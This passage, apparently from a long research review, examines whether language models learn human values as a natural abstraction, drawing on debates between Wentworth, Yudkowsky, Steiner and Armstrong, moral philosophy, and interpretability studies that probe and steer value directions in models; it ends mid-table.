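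He starts from an extreme case in which nobody can reliably translate human concepts into the AI's. Developers then couldn't give the AI human values as a goal. They also couldn't get it to follow instructions faithfully, because instructions are made of human concepts. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own idea of "humans", and might replace people with something easier to maintain. Tools for examining the AI's internals would find only loose correlations with human concepts. He allows one possible exception, *corrigibility*, which is roughly a willingness to let people correct the AI or switch it off. This concept might be so natural that even a very alien mind could represent it.

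Wentworth said this was oversimplified. In a more realistic version, a translation exists but is very long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the AI.

One participant objected that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't use human science, because it wouldn't understand the books. It would have to rediscover everything by experiment, which would give people plenty of time to switch it off. This handicap would affect any system that learns mostly from human writing, though not an AI that already modeled the world as quantum fields, so the objection makes the extreme case less likely in practice.

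Wentworth gave his 10–20% estimate before Yudkowsky replied, and it covers only a broad failure of shared concepts. Yudkowsky's reply suggests a partial failure, in which AI systems share "electron" and perhaps "tree" with people but not "pain" or "fair". That would weaken premise 2 nearly as much.

### A parallel dispute in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers began debating a similar question decades earlier. They disagree about *thick concepts* such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe an action and evaluate it. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that they think you can separate a thick concept into a description and an evaluation. If so, an outsider could learn the descriptive part of "brave" and pick out brave actions without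 admiring any of them.

John McDowell disputed this in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to count up in twos, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. The earlier examples do not by themselves rule out this continuation. Other people write 1,002 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

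McDowell thought that evaluative concepts might depend on shared reactions too. Brave actions, for example, may have nothing in common that you could recognise without considering what people admire about them. Philosophers call such a concept *shapeless*. If bravery is shapeless, an outsider who had memorised many examples of brave actions could not tell which new actions were brave.

McDowell argued only that an outsider must try to make sense of the admiration to learn the concept, not that the outsider must share it. His argument therefore allows that an AI that feels nothing could learn the concept if it had a good model of what people admire and why.

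*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, argues against particularism, the view that no finite set of exceptionless principles connects descriptions of actions to moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this outlook to Aristotle, who thought moral generalisations hold only "for the most part".

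Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from how descriptions of an action change people's moral judgements. You might judge that someone was wrong to break a promise, change your mind when you learn that breaking it saved a life, and change it back when you learn that it also cost many more lives. People learn moral terms from a finite number of cases like this and then apply them to new ones. Jackson and his colleagues argue that nobody could do this unless right actions shared some descriptive pattern, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn.

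A defender of McDowell can reply that the pattern exists but is visible only to people with human concerns. Jokes are a good comparison. No list of topics or words picks out the funny ones, but people often agree on whether a new joke is funny because the same things make them laugh. The shortest description of what funny jokes have in common may be that people laugh at them. If moral concepts are similar, Jackson and his colleagues are right that there is a learnable pattern, and McDowell is right that an outsider can't find it without also learning how people react.

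A standard result in learning theory gives a rough idea of how much data that might take. Suppose a learner considers N possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and chooses any rule that fits all the examples. To be 99% sure of misjudging no more than 1% of similar new cases, it is enough to have

(ln N + ln 100) / 0.01

labelled examples. If human nature has already narrowed a person's options to 32 rules, about 800 examples are enough. An outsider who starts with 2^1,000,000 possible rules needs about 69 million. That is far more than anyone could collect in a lifetime, but it is not obviously out of reach for a system that learns from trillions of words.

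The formula does not account for the computing power needed to search through the rules. It also gives no guarantee about cases that differ in kind from the examples, where McDowell's argument is strongest.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people revise their concepts when they meet sufficiently strange situations, and that their values influence the revisions. The essay raises this as an objection to the approach of some researchers, who hope to avoid teaching an AI values by teaching it only neutral concepts, using questions such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. The AI would describe the effects of its plans, and people would judge them.

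Doctors have already revised "dead" in this way. Ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so doctors could no longer rely on the traditional signs of death. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion based on the brain. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals, and disputes over obtaining organs for transplants. You could not have predicted this change from a list of patients doctors had previously declared dead. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI can learn human concepts without learning values. It is a weaker objection to Wentworth's argument, because his AI would learn from ordinary data, which include plenty of evidence of what people care about.

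### People who lack an experience

Psychologists can study how much of a concept people learn when they lack an experience that most others have. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But when the researchers described unfamiliar objects, both groups made similar guesses about which kinds would have a consistent colour, and gave similar reasons for them. The blind participants could apply the concept to new cases without ever having seen a colour.

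Psychopathy is a closer comparison, because people with it tend to feel little guilt or empathy. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prison inmates with varying degrees of psychopathy in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). The inmates had to separate acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them from acts that are wrong only because of a rule. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, although some individual traits did.

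Both groups have human brains and have lived among other people, so they are much more like other people than an AI is. But these results make it hard to argue that nobody can learn a concept without the feeling that usually goes with it.

### What a system trained only to predict should learn

The reader who proposed reward abstractions would expect a system trained only on prediction to learn "tree" well but values badly, perhaps as many separate rules with no single concept behind them. McDowell's argument suggests that the system will misjudge unfamiliar cases if it has learned only surface features, such as the words that tend to appear near "brave". Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument suggests that a capable enough system with enough examples should apply the concept correctly to new cases, whether or not it has human feelings.

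*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that current AIs need to understand concepts such as "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early, though they can understand them without being motivated by them. This is strong evidence against the idea that only minds with human rewards can understand such concepts. This evidence is a less serious problem for McDowell, because people explain what they admire in their writing, and a system that learns from that writing has a chance to make sense of their admiration.

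Yudkowsky's view is harder to test by asking an AI questions, because he does not deny that a capable AI could predict human judgements. Correct answers about what people find cruel therefore barely count against him. He predicts that the AI's internal concepts will resemble human ones for electrons but not for values, whereas Wentworth's argument implies a short translation between the AI's concepts and human ones in both cases. Testing these predictions requires examining the concepts inside the models. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant thought that researchers had already found enough recognisable concepts in language models to prove Wentworth right, but the first author on one of those studies considered the results weak evidence either way.

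## Several concepts that fit "human values" equally well

If a predictor can learn concepts that depend on human feelings without having those feelings, it may learn several that could reasonably be called "human values". A reader of Wentworth's 2020 essay gave an example. The reader thinks it is good to eat less but strongly wants to overeat, and so alternates between binges and fasts. An AI that studied this pattern might conclude that the reader wants to alternate, but the reader regards only the resolution to eat less as their true values.

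### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner, whose 2019 scheme resembled Wentworth's, stated the objection generally in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022). People describe one another using many vocabularies, and more than one of these includes something called "human values". If none of the resulting concepts is natural, Wentworth's plan fails. But if one is, Steiner thought it just as plausible that nearly all are. The concepts might even blend into one another, so that natural abstractions would not form a discrete set.

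The reader with the eating problem listed some of the vocabularies: ethical norms, drives, desires, Freud's theory and the "family system" model, which treats a mind as a group of parts. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that some of these theories, such as Freud's, are wrong, but the rest describe different aspects of the mind, and a good predictor has to cover all of those aspects, including values. The reader then said that a robot should follow a person's decision to fast, not the desire to eat. The defender answered that people have distinguished desires from decisions for 2,500 years, which suggests that both are natural abstractions.

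That answer supports Steiner's point as much as Wentworth's. If an AI has natural concepts of both, developers still have to get it to serve the right one. Steiner didn't think this made the plan hopeless. He wrote that the structure of the world would do "most of the work" instead of almost all of it, so developers would have to choose their examples more carefully and judge the results by higher standards.

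### Three accounts of one eater

Imagine a woman called Nora who says she wants to eat less and usually does. On evenings alone, though, she binges about 30% of the time. A common way to model such choices is

P(binge) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + b))

Here v is how much more Nora values a binge than a light dinner, and it is negative if she values the binge less. Everything else that pushes her towards or away from a binge, such as impulse or shame, goes into b. Her mood varies from evening to evening, so the formula gives a probability. To get 30%, v + b has to be about −0.85, and at least three accounts of Nora achieve this:

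| Account of Nora | v | b | v + b | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants moderation but is weak-willed | −3 | +2.15 | −0.85 | Keep tempting food out of the house |
| She wants both light meals and some binges | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | Leave her alone |
| She wants binges but feels social shame | +2 | −2.85 | −0.85 | Help her feel less ashamed |

The accounts make the same prediction but attribute different values to her, and an AI that wanted to help would act differently under each.

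More observations may not show which account is right. Suppose Nora never binges in front of friends. Shame explains this easily, but so does weak will, if company strengthens her resolve. If she wants both, she may prefer talking with them to eating. All three accounts can also explain why she says she wants to eat less. She may mean it, she may be mentioning only half of what she wants, or she may be saying what she thinks people expect.

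Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a simple version of the problem in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent keeps pressing button 0 until an observer presses a button marked X, which makes the agent switch to button 1. Pressing X again makes it switch back. The agent may want to press button 0 and be overridden by X, or it may want to press button 1 and need X to let it. It may also want to press 0 at some times and 1 at others. In Nora's case, her friends going home corresponds to the observer pressing X.

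### Ranking the candidates

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. On this view, a concept is more natural when efficient learning methods favour it more strongly and when it is easier to find in efficient models of the world. AI systems should then use the most natural candidate, so it matters less that others exist.

The reviewer of *Alignment By Default* who compared weak labels to pointing at power outlets also thought naturalness was a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would hardly ever occur to them when making sense of what they see, whereas "tree" occurs to them immediately.

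Some concepts are more natural than others, which is a good reason to ignore candidates as odd as "head or thumb". This helps less in Nora's case, because the most natural concept may be the wrong one. She shares her craving for rich food with most people and many animals, and it helps predict supermarket sales, advertising and whether bears will raid dustbins. Her considered opinion about how much to eat helps predict far less, perhaps which books she buys and what she tells her doctor. If naturalness depends on usefulness for prediction, the craving could easily rank higher, and an AI that served it would keep supplying her with rich food.

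The same could happen with values in general. One reader of Steiner's essay pointed out that actual human values include favouring one's own group and judgements based on disgust. If the most natural concept of human values includes these, different AI systems might all converge on it, and developers who wanted something better would have to work against that convergence.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that people, if fully informed, would be happy for powerful systems to pursue. It tentatively guesses that the most natural candidate is the "minimal latents" of these values, rather than the values themselves. A participant in the discussion explained the minimal latents as a minimal model of what different models of human values have in common. Another participant objected that this sounded like the same obstacle the essay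 claimed to remove. The reply was that an AI could pursue the minimal model without threatening humanity's survival or future.

That would be a valuable result, but the discussion contains no argument for it. In all three accounts, Nora enjoys food and cares about her friends, but the accounts differ even on whether v is positive, so their common part contains no guidance about binges. An AI that gently promoted the common part might do no harm, but one that optimised hard for it could sacrifice everything it left out, which is the danger Yudkowsky described in *Value is Fragile*. The guess also starts from ideal values, so to check it, one would first have to distinguish those from the rival concepts.

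### Why simplicity does not settle it

Nothing limits the ties to three. You can choose any value of v you like and set b to −0.85 − v. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They describe a person with two components. The *reward function* R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, a pair (p, R) fits the person when

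p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Nora's behaviour therefore can't rule out that she cares only about collecting stamps, but has a planner so bad that she eats exactly as she does and never buys a stamp.

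Such ignorance can lead to bad choices. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall possible at all.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that in any reasonable programming language, these absurd explanations of Nora are about as short as an explanation of her can be:

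- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

A programmer who had a program for Nora's behaviour could turn it into any of these with a few extra lines. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. To get it, you reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner treat each reward as if it had the opposite sign. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, but under the new explanation the person hates everything they seemed to love.

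The table of accounts contains a milder version of the problem. The row in which Nora wants both is the simplest, because it sets b to zero and needs no account of impulse or shame. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong writes that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational, and that this is not the explanation we want. One reader pointed out that, under this explanation, a friend who got drunk and knocked over a dresser would have planned the whole thing.

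Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their several arguments is that a sensible explanation has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a person would have to include many details like these.

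A critic answered that the sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they are the shortest program plus a few extra lines. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The critic also thought the same argument would count against physics, since a "law of nature" that just listed every event in history would fit the data as well as the real laws do, and physicists don't worry about that.

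This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but an explanation and its opposite are so close in length that the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter. Armstrong explains why such ties matter more for preferences than for physics. Suppose a theory says that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Any calculation would come out the same under this theory as under Einstein's. But an AI that acted on the wrong explanation of what Nora wants could do the opposite of what it should.

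### Assumptions that would break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. According to their theorem, nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour and simplicity alone.

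For example, you might assume that what Nora says after a good night's sleep is better evidence of her values than what she does late in the evening. That would count against the account in which she wants binges. Another possible assumption, from *Ethics is not geometry*, is that a mental habit is a bias if it pushes people's answers in the same direction across many areas. If Nora also overspends and can't put down her phone, this rule favours the account in which her will is weak. If she loses control only with food, the rule doesn't settle the question.

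A third way to break the tie is to examine the person's mental procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger, and she decides to stay in. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing money to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but her mental procedure is different.

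The defender of the hypothesis gave a similar answer in the case of the reader who binged. Wentworth's AI would learn to predict the world in general, including brain scans and psychological experiments as well as meals. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who sees only behaviour, so it does not apply directly to such an AI. If a scan showed that Nora felt a surge of shame just before she refused a slice of cake, that would be evidence for one account over the others.

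But even complete knowledge of her brain might not be enough to identify her values. Suppose researchers found both a craving for cake and a resolution not to eat it, and measured the strength of each. They could count the craving as one of her values or as an obstacle to them, and their predictions would be the same either way. In the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reader gave the example of heroin. People who try it usually behave as if they want more, so an AI could decide that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake.

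### What a predictor learns from what people say

A system trained on text sees many examples of how people make these distinctions. Novels, advice columns and diet books are full of people giving in to temptation, but hardly anyone describes eating a salad that way. A system has to learn this pattern to predict the text. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default*, which has the same title as Wentworth's, argues more generally that systems that learn language at scale also learn human norms.

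Armstrong points out that a statement is just another piece of behaviour. If Nora says she wants to eat less, you need a further assumption to decide whether to believe her. But a text predictor makes better predictions if it learns when people are lying, boasting or being polite, so the assumptions missing from the theorem are probably present in the predictor, as facts about how people judge one another. They don't have to be simple, because the predictor has already learned them.

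But people's assumptions conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The writer of a strict diet book might blame Nora's binges on weak will. A critic of diets might blame her shame, and a food lover might not see a problem. A model that predicts text well would learn all three accounts and who tends to believe each. It would also have a concept of what people *say* they value, which may fit developers' labels better than any of the three accounts.

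So a network trained on text probably has several concepts of human values, but perhaps not very many, and a short list of candidates may be enough. If the list has eight concepts, three well-chosen yes-or-no labels can pick out one.

The labels have to come from cases where the candidates disagree, though. If two concepts agree about 99% of ordinary situations, the chance that 100 randomly chosen labels include none that separates them is

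0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 300 labels the chance drops to about 5%. Developers could do better by deliberately looking for disputed cases, but then they would have to decide who is right about Nora.

### Cases that nobody's values cover

Sometimes none of the candidate concepts provides an answer. Suppose an inventor offers Nora a device that produces every sensation of a feast without any food. Her views about binges come from a life in which tasting food and eating it always went together. She may have no view about the device until she has used it for a while, and different experiences could lead her to different views.

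Rohin Shah objected to human values as a target in the Alignment Newsletter because of cases like this. An AI that had learned Nora's present values would have to extend them to the device somehow, and she might not like the result. Shah considered adding the process by which people form their values to the target, but values and process together seemed to him much less like a natural abstraction.

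An AI trained to "be helpful", as Shah preferred, could ask Nora about the device, let her try it and accept that she might change her mind. It would not have to decide beforehand whether she really wants to binge.

"Helpful" has several natural meanings too. Suppose Nora asks her AI assistant at breakfast to refuse any late-night orders for cake, then orders one at 11 p.m. The assistant could be helpful by following her latest request, by following the one she made when she was calm, or by doing what is best for her health. The hypothesis's defender warned the reader who binged against wanting a robot that cared only about people's decisions, because decisions don't fully determine values. Shah's other suggestion, "do what we want on reflection", might settle which meaning to use in principle, but it is close to what an ideal philosopher would conclude, which may not be a natural abstraction.

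Shah's target still has a practical advantage. If the assistant wrongly refuses the cake, Nora can complain the next morning, and a helpful assistant will take the complaint seriously. An AI with a fixed and mistaken idea of her values might treat the complaint as another sign of weak will.

A reader of *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* suggested a still more modest target. Natural abstractions might only need to be good enough for an AI to complete one technical task without strange side effects and then shut down safely. The task could be to make working digital copies of particular people, who would then have time to study the harder problem of human values. The AI would still have to know which side effects people would mind, though not what Nora wants for dinner. What people would mind also depends on their values, but perhaps mainly on the ones that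 nearly everyone shares.

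## Whether good predictors contain a simple representation of values

Wentworth's claim covers only systems that have limited capacity and have to predict people, and he thought a simple embedding of values was likely but not certain in those systems. People who find premise 2 obvious sometimes make a broader claim, that any good world model must learn human values because people are part of the world. Researchers can now check part of Wentworth's claim by looking for values inside language models.

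### Where "must" is too strong

A system powerful enough to simulate people in detail, like the one in Wentworth's molecule-level example, would not need a concept of human values. It might not have to simulate all of the roughly 10²⁸ atoms in a human body. Simulating brain cells might be enough, and a brain has only about 10¹¹ of those, with at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. Lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle than scale, since no training set records the connections in anyone's brain.

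The other exception is a system that never has to predict people. A reader of the 2020 essay imagined a model good enough at nuclear physics to design fusion reactors. If the model learned only from measurements of plasmas and magnets, a concept of fairness would not improve its predictions. So even if every predictor of people learns human values, some dangerous systems might not.

Neither exception applies to today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The forum post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that such models will almost certainly learn concepts like betrayal and fairness. What people do to each other depends on these values, and people talk about them constantly. Suppose a man in a novel sells his sister's diary to a newspaper, and they meet again at a funeral. Her words to him are much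 easier to predict if you know that he betrayed her. The post reports finding no simpler set of concepts that would predict so much human behaviour, and expects models to learn these ones about as vaguely as people do.

This is a good argument for "betrayal" but a weaker one for "human values", because a model could have hundreds of concepts like this without having one that covers them all. Failing to imagine a simpler alternative is also weak evidence that none exists.

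### The laziness objection

Charlie Steiner's *Take 5* suggests an alternative. It calls neural networks "lazy" because once they find one way to solve a problem, training does little to make them find another. Researchers call this gradient starvation. If the first solution relies on a crude concept, the network may never form a better one, and which concept it finds first may depend on how training began.

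A shortcut that predicts well can weaken the pressure on a network to learn the real concept. When a network learns to answer yes-or-no questions with the usual measure of error, training corrects its output after each example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose it has to predict whether a character will forgive a friend. With no clue, p is 0.5. If counting angry words raises p to 0.95 in most stories, the correction falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so those stories push the network only a tenth as hard towards a real concept of betrayal.

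Stories in which someone politely betrays a friend would still cause large prediction errors. They may be rare, but even one sentence in a million adds up to many in a training set of trillions of words. The objection is therefore strongest for small models and for distinctions that rarely affect what people write.

Steiner admitted that he might be attacking a weak version of the hypothesis. He distinguished concepts that many agents would find useful from vital concepts, which certain tasks require. Training strongly pushes networks to learn the vital ones, but he suspected that these are very basic, such as "discrete object". One reply proposed an intermediate standard, under which natural abstractions are the concepts that systems converge on when local pressures shape them step by step. This standard allows for systems that miss some useful concepts because a step-by-step search can't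 reach them.

Steiner saw three ways to respond. Developers could make systems less lazy, but only in a controlled way, because laziness saves effort and may keep a system away from strange solutions. They could look only for concepts that a learner with a humanlike search would find. Or they could use information about people to guide which concepts the system learns. The third option gives up much of the original argument's appeal, which was that the right concepts would appear without anyone aiming for them.

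### How probes and steering work

To look for a value inside a model, researchers often train a *linear probe*. They collect some texts that involve the value and some that don't, run the model on each text and record its activations at one layer. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations:

P(value present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe separates the two kinds of text, and w then gives a direction for the value.

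Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but three are enough for an example. Let x = (1, 2, 5), w = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and b = 0. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the probe gives a probability of 0.40.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. *Steering* tests for this by changing the activations while the model is running and checking whether its answers change. For example, adding three times w to x gives (3.4, 0.2, 5), which raises the weighted sum to 2.6 and the probe's probability to 0.93. Those increases follow from arithmetic alone, so they don't show whether the model uses the information.

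Probes are deliberately simple. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a more complex probe might learn the concept itself, while a linear one shows that the information is explicit in the model and not merely recoverable. Linear probes are therefore a reasonable test for Wentworth's "simple embedding", but they would miss a concept stored in scrambled form, which would still count as present under the 2025 theorem on natural latents.

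### Directions for individual values

In July 2025, Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, searched language models for the ten groups of values in Schwartz's circle. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write texts that expressed each value and texts that didn't. In their first texts for "security", words such as "digital", "online" and "financial" were common in the positive examples and rare in the others, so the probe trained on them partly learned to detect writing about computers and money.

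They solved this by having GPT-4o rewrite each positive example so that the characters acted on the opposite value and little else changed. With 100 such pairs for each value, they trained new probes and used the resulting directions for steering. Three human raters judged the answers of one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. By their judgment, steering made it put the chosen value first in 79–87% of cases, compared with 30–43% when the researchers told it to play someone who held that value.

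However, when Jin and colleagues applied steering to every question, the model's score on four unrelated subjects fell from 0.476 to 0.272, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing on questions with four options. They recovered most of the loss by adding a filter that turned steering on only for questions about values.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026, first released in September 2025), Han, Lim and colleagues asked whether a model expresses a value in the same way when it does so unprompted as when it is told to. They took 26,334 questions from real chatbot conversations and collected two sets of answers, one without instructions and one with instructions to prioritise a particular value. Another language model marked which answers expressed the value. For each set, they subtracted the average activations for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those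 that did, which gave them two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values.

The researchers did most of their analysis on three models, Qwen2.5 in two sizes and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked their conclusions on four more. The two directions for a value partly overlapped, and directions found in English also worked in other languages, as you would expect if the models have a concept of the value that doesn't depend on particular words. But each direction also had a part that the other lacked. The part found only with instructions made models more obedient in general, even in tasks such as translation that have little to do with values, so using that direction to measure "benevolence" would partly measure obedience.

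*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the widest range of tests. It used six models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and ten values that included patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each value on abstract discussions of it, then tested the probes on stories in which the value appeared only through what people did. For example, the probe for curiosity should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary they found in an attic, even though the word "curiosity" never appears. The probes generally responded more to stories about their own value than to stories about other values, and the same was true of written reasoning about decisions.

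Steering along these directions changed whether a model judged that a story involved the value and which of two actions it chose. It did not change the model's judgements about abstract discussions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. Their data also support the simpler explanation that the models were already almost certain whether each abstract passage concerned the value, so moderate steering could not change their answers. The researchers had removed such near-certain cases from the other two tests.

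The labels in *BACH-V* limit what these results can show. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 by how much it brought the value to mind. A story about a soldier who deserts his friends would bring courage to mind, and so would a story about one who saves them. A probe trained on such labels can therefore be very good at detecting talk about courage without detecting whether anyone was brave or whether bravery was the right choice. Jin and colleagues' pairs are better in this respect because the two texts in a pair share a topic and differ in how people act. But even these pairs show only whether someone acts on a value, and leave out whether the benefits of doing so outweighed the drawbacks.

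### One moral direction or several

Older work suggested that a model might have a single direction for right and wrong. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in BERT, an early language model from Google. An action's position along this direction roughly matched people's judgements of whether one should do it.

Later studies have mostly found several directions. Many of them use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes adds liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found separate directions for the first five. These formed while the models were learning to predict text, and later training changed them selectively. The timing supports Wentworth, who expected prediction alone to produce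 such concepts.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how separate the directions are by training six probes, one for each foundation, on small models that had learned only to predict text. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable parameters and only 64 training texts. A probe with that many parameters can usually separate 64 texts however they are labeled, so accuracy on new texts matters much more than accuracy on the training texts.

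To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75°. For a matching set of concepts unrelated to morality, it was only 0.013. If every pair of moral directions had a cosine of exactly 0.26, one shared axis would account for

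(1 + 5 × 0.26) / 6 ≈ 0.38

of their combined squared length. Six perpendicular directions would give 0.17 and six identical ones would give 1. So the models had something like a general moral direction, but it captured well under half of what the probes had learned.

Even this shared axis may not separate good from bad. The probes learned to distinguish sentences about morality from neutral ones, which Reblitz-Richardson calls "a low bar". The axis might also partly reflect how emotional a sentence is.

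The same study used 300 dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. New probes recognised dilemmas with 94% accuracy. The direction for a conflict between care and authority lay mostly outside the plane formed by the care and authority directions, so the models represented the conflict as more than a combination of the two. These results don't show which side the models would favour, so they are evidence about the inputs to human values but not about how people weigh them.

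Some models also mix up different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used sentences about 17 actions, from very wrong to very admirable, with varying numbers of grammatical errors. A second set varied the price of an object in the background. For example, a kidney donor notices either a cheap Casio or an expensive Omega on the nurse's wrist. People easily kept these qualities apart. Their ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. The model gave a low grammar score to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children. Its price ratings correlated more strongly with how moral the action was (0.73) than with the real prices (at most 0.30).

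When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in this model, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This shows that the moral direction had been interfering with the model's judgements of price.

The result fits Steiner's objection, since the model seems to use one crude concept of "good" in place of several finer ones. But the crude concepts here are those of grammar and price. The same model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's, and neither grammar nor price affected them. Larger commercial models did not confuse morality with grammar, although morality still influenced the price ratings of GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model. Models trained on more text also tended to confuse morality and grammar less, but most of that pattern came from one family of models.

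### General directions that are not human values

Researchers have found some much more general directions, but these concern the model's own situation. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had a language model write conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They compared the activations of another model, Qwen3-8B, just before and just after the assistant satisfied the rule. Activation along the resulting direction also tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence on mathematics problems and dropped when it abandoned a line of reasoning. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for how well things are likely to turn out for the learner, so a model could score high on this axis while successfully carrying out a harmful plan.

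In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding a general direction for what a model prefers. They offered models pairs of tasks, recorded which one the model chose, and trained a probe to predict how strongly it favoured each task. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's preferences among new tasks, and at 0.83 when the probe had seen no tasks on the same topic. By adding the probe's direction to the model's activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other, they could make the model choose either task about 99% of the time.

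However, the direction tracked the preferences of whichever character the model was playing, not a fixed set of human values. The probe normally scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones, but it scored them 1.15 points higher when the researchers told the model to play an evil character. A developer who mistook the direction for human values could strengthen the evil character's preferences.

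*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports a similarly broad direction for how good or bad an experience is. Steering along it changed models' choices in five cases. In the three models where the researchers compared the two, applying the direction to the model's own visits to a place had almost the same effect as applying it to visits by a character called Maya. The effects were small in a model trained only on prediction and grew with further training. Prediction alone may therefore produce a representation that has little influence on a model's choices until later training increases that influence.

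### How closely the concepts match people's

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging results. They used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions to score each action on ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. They then compared the scores for a sample of 16,135 actions with the activations of 23 models, the largest of which had 235 billion parameters.

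They averaged the activations for the most typical examples of each category, then compared each virtue with its opposite vice. If a model separates good from bad, the cosine similarity between the two averages should be negative.

| Pair | Average cosine | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
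| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

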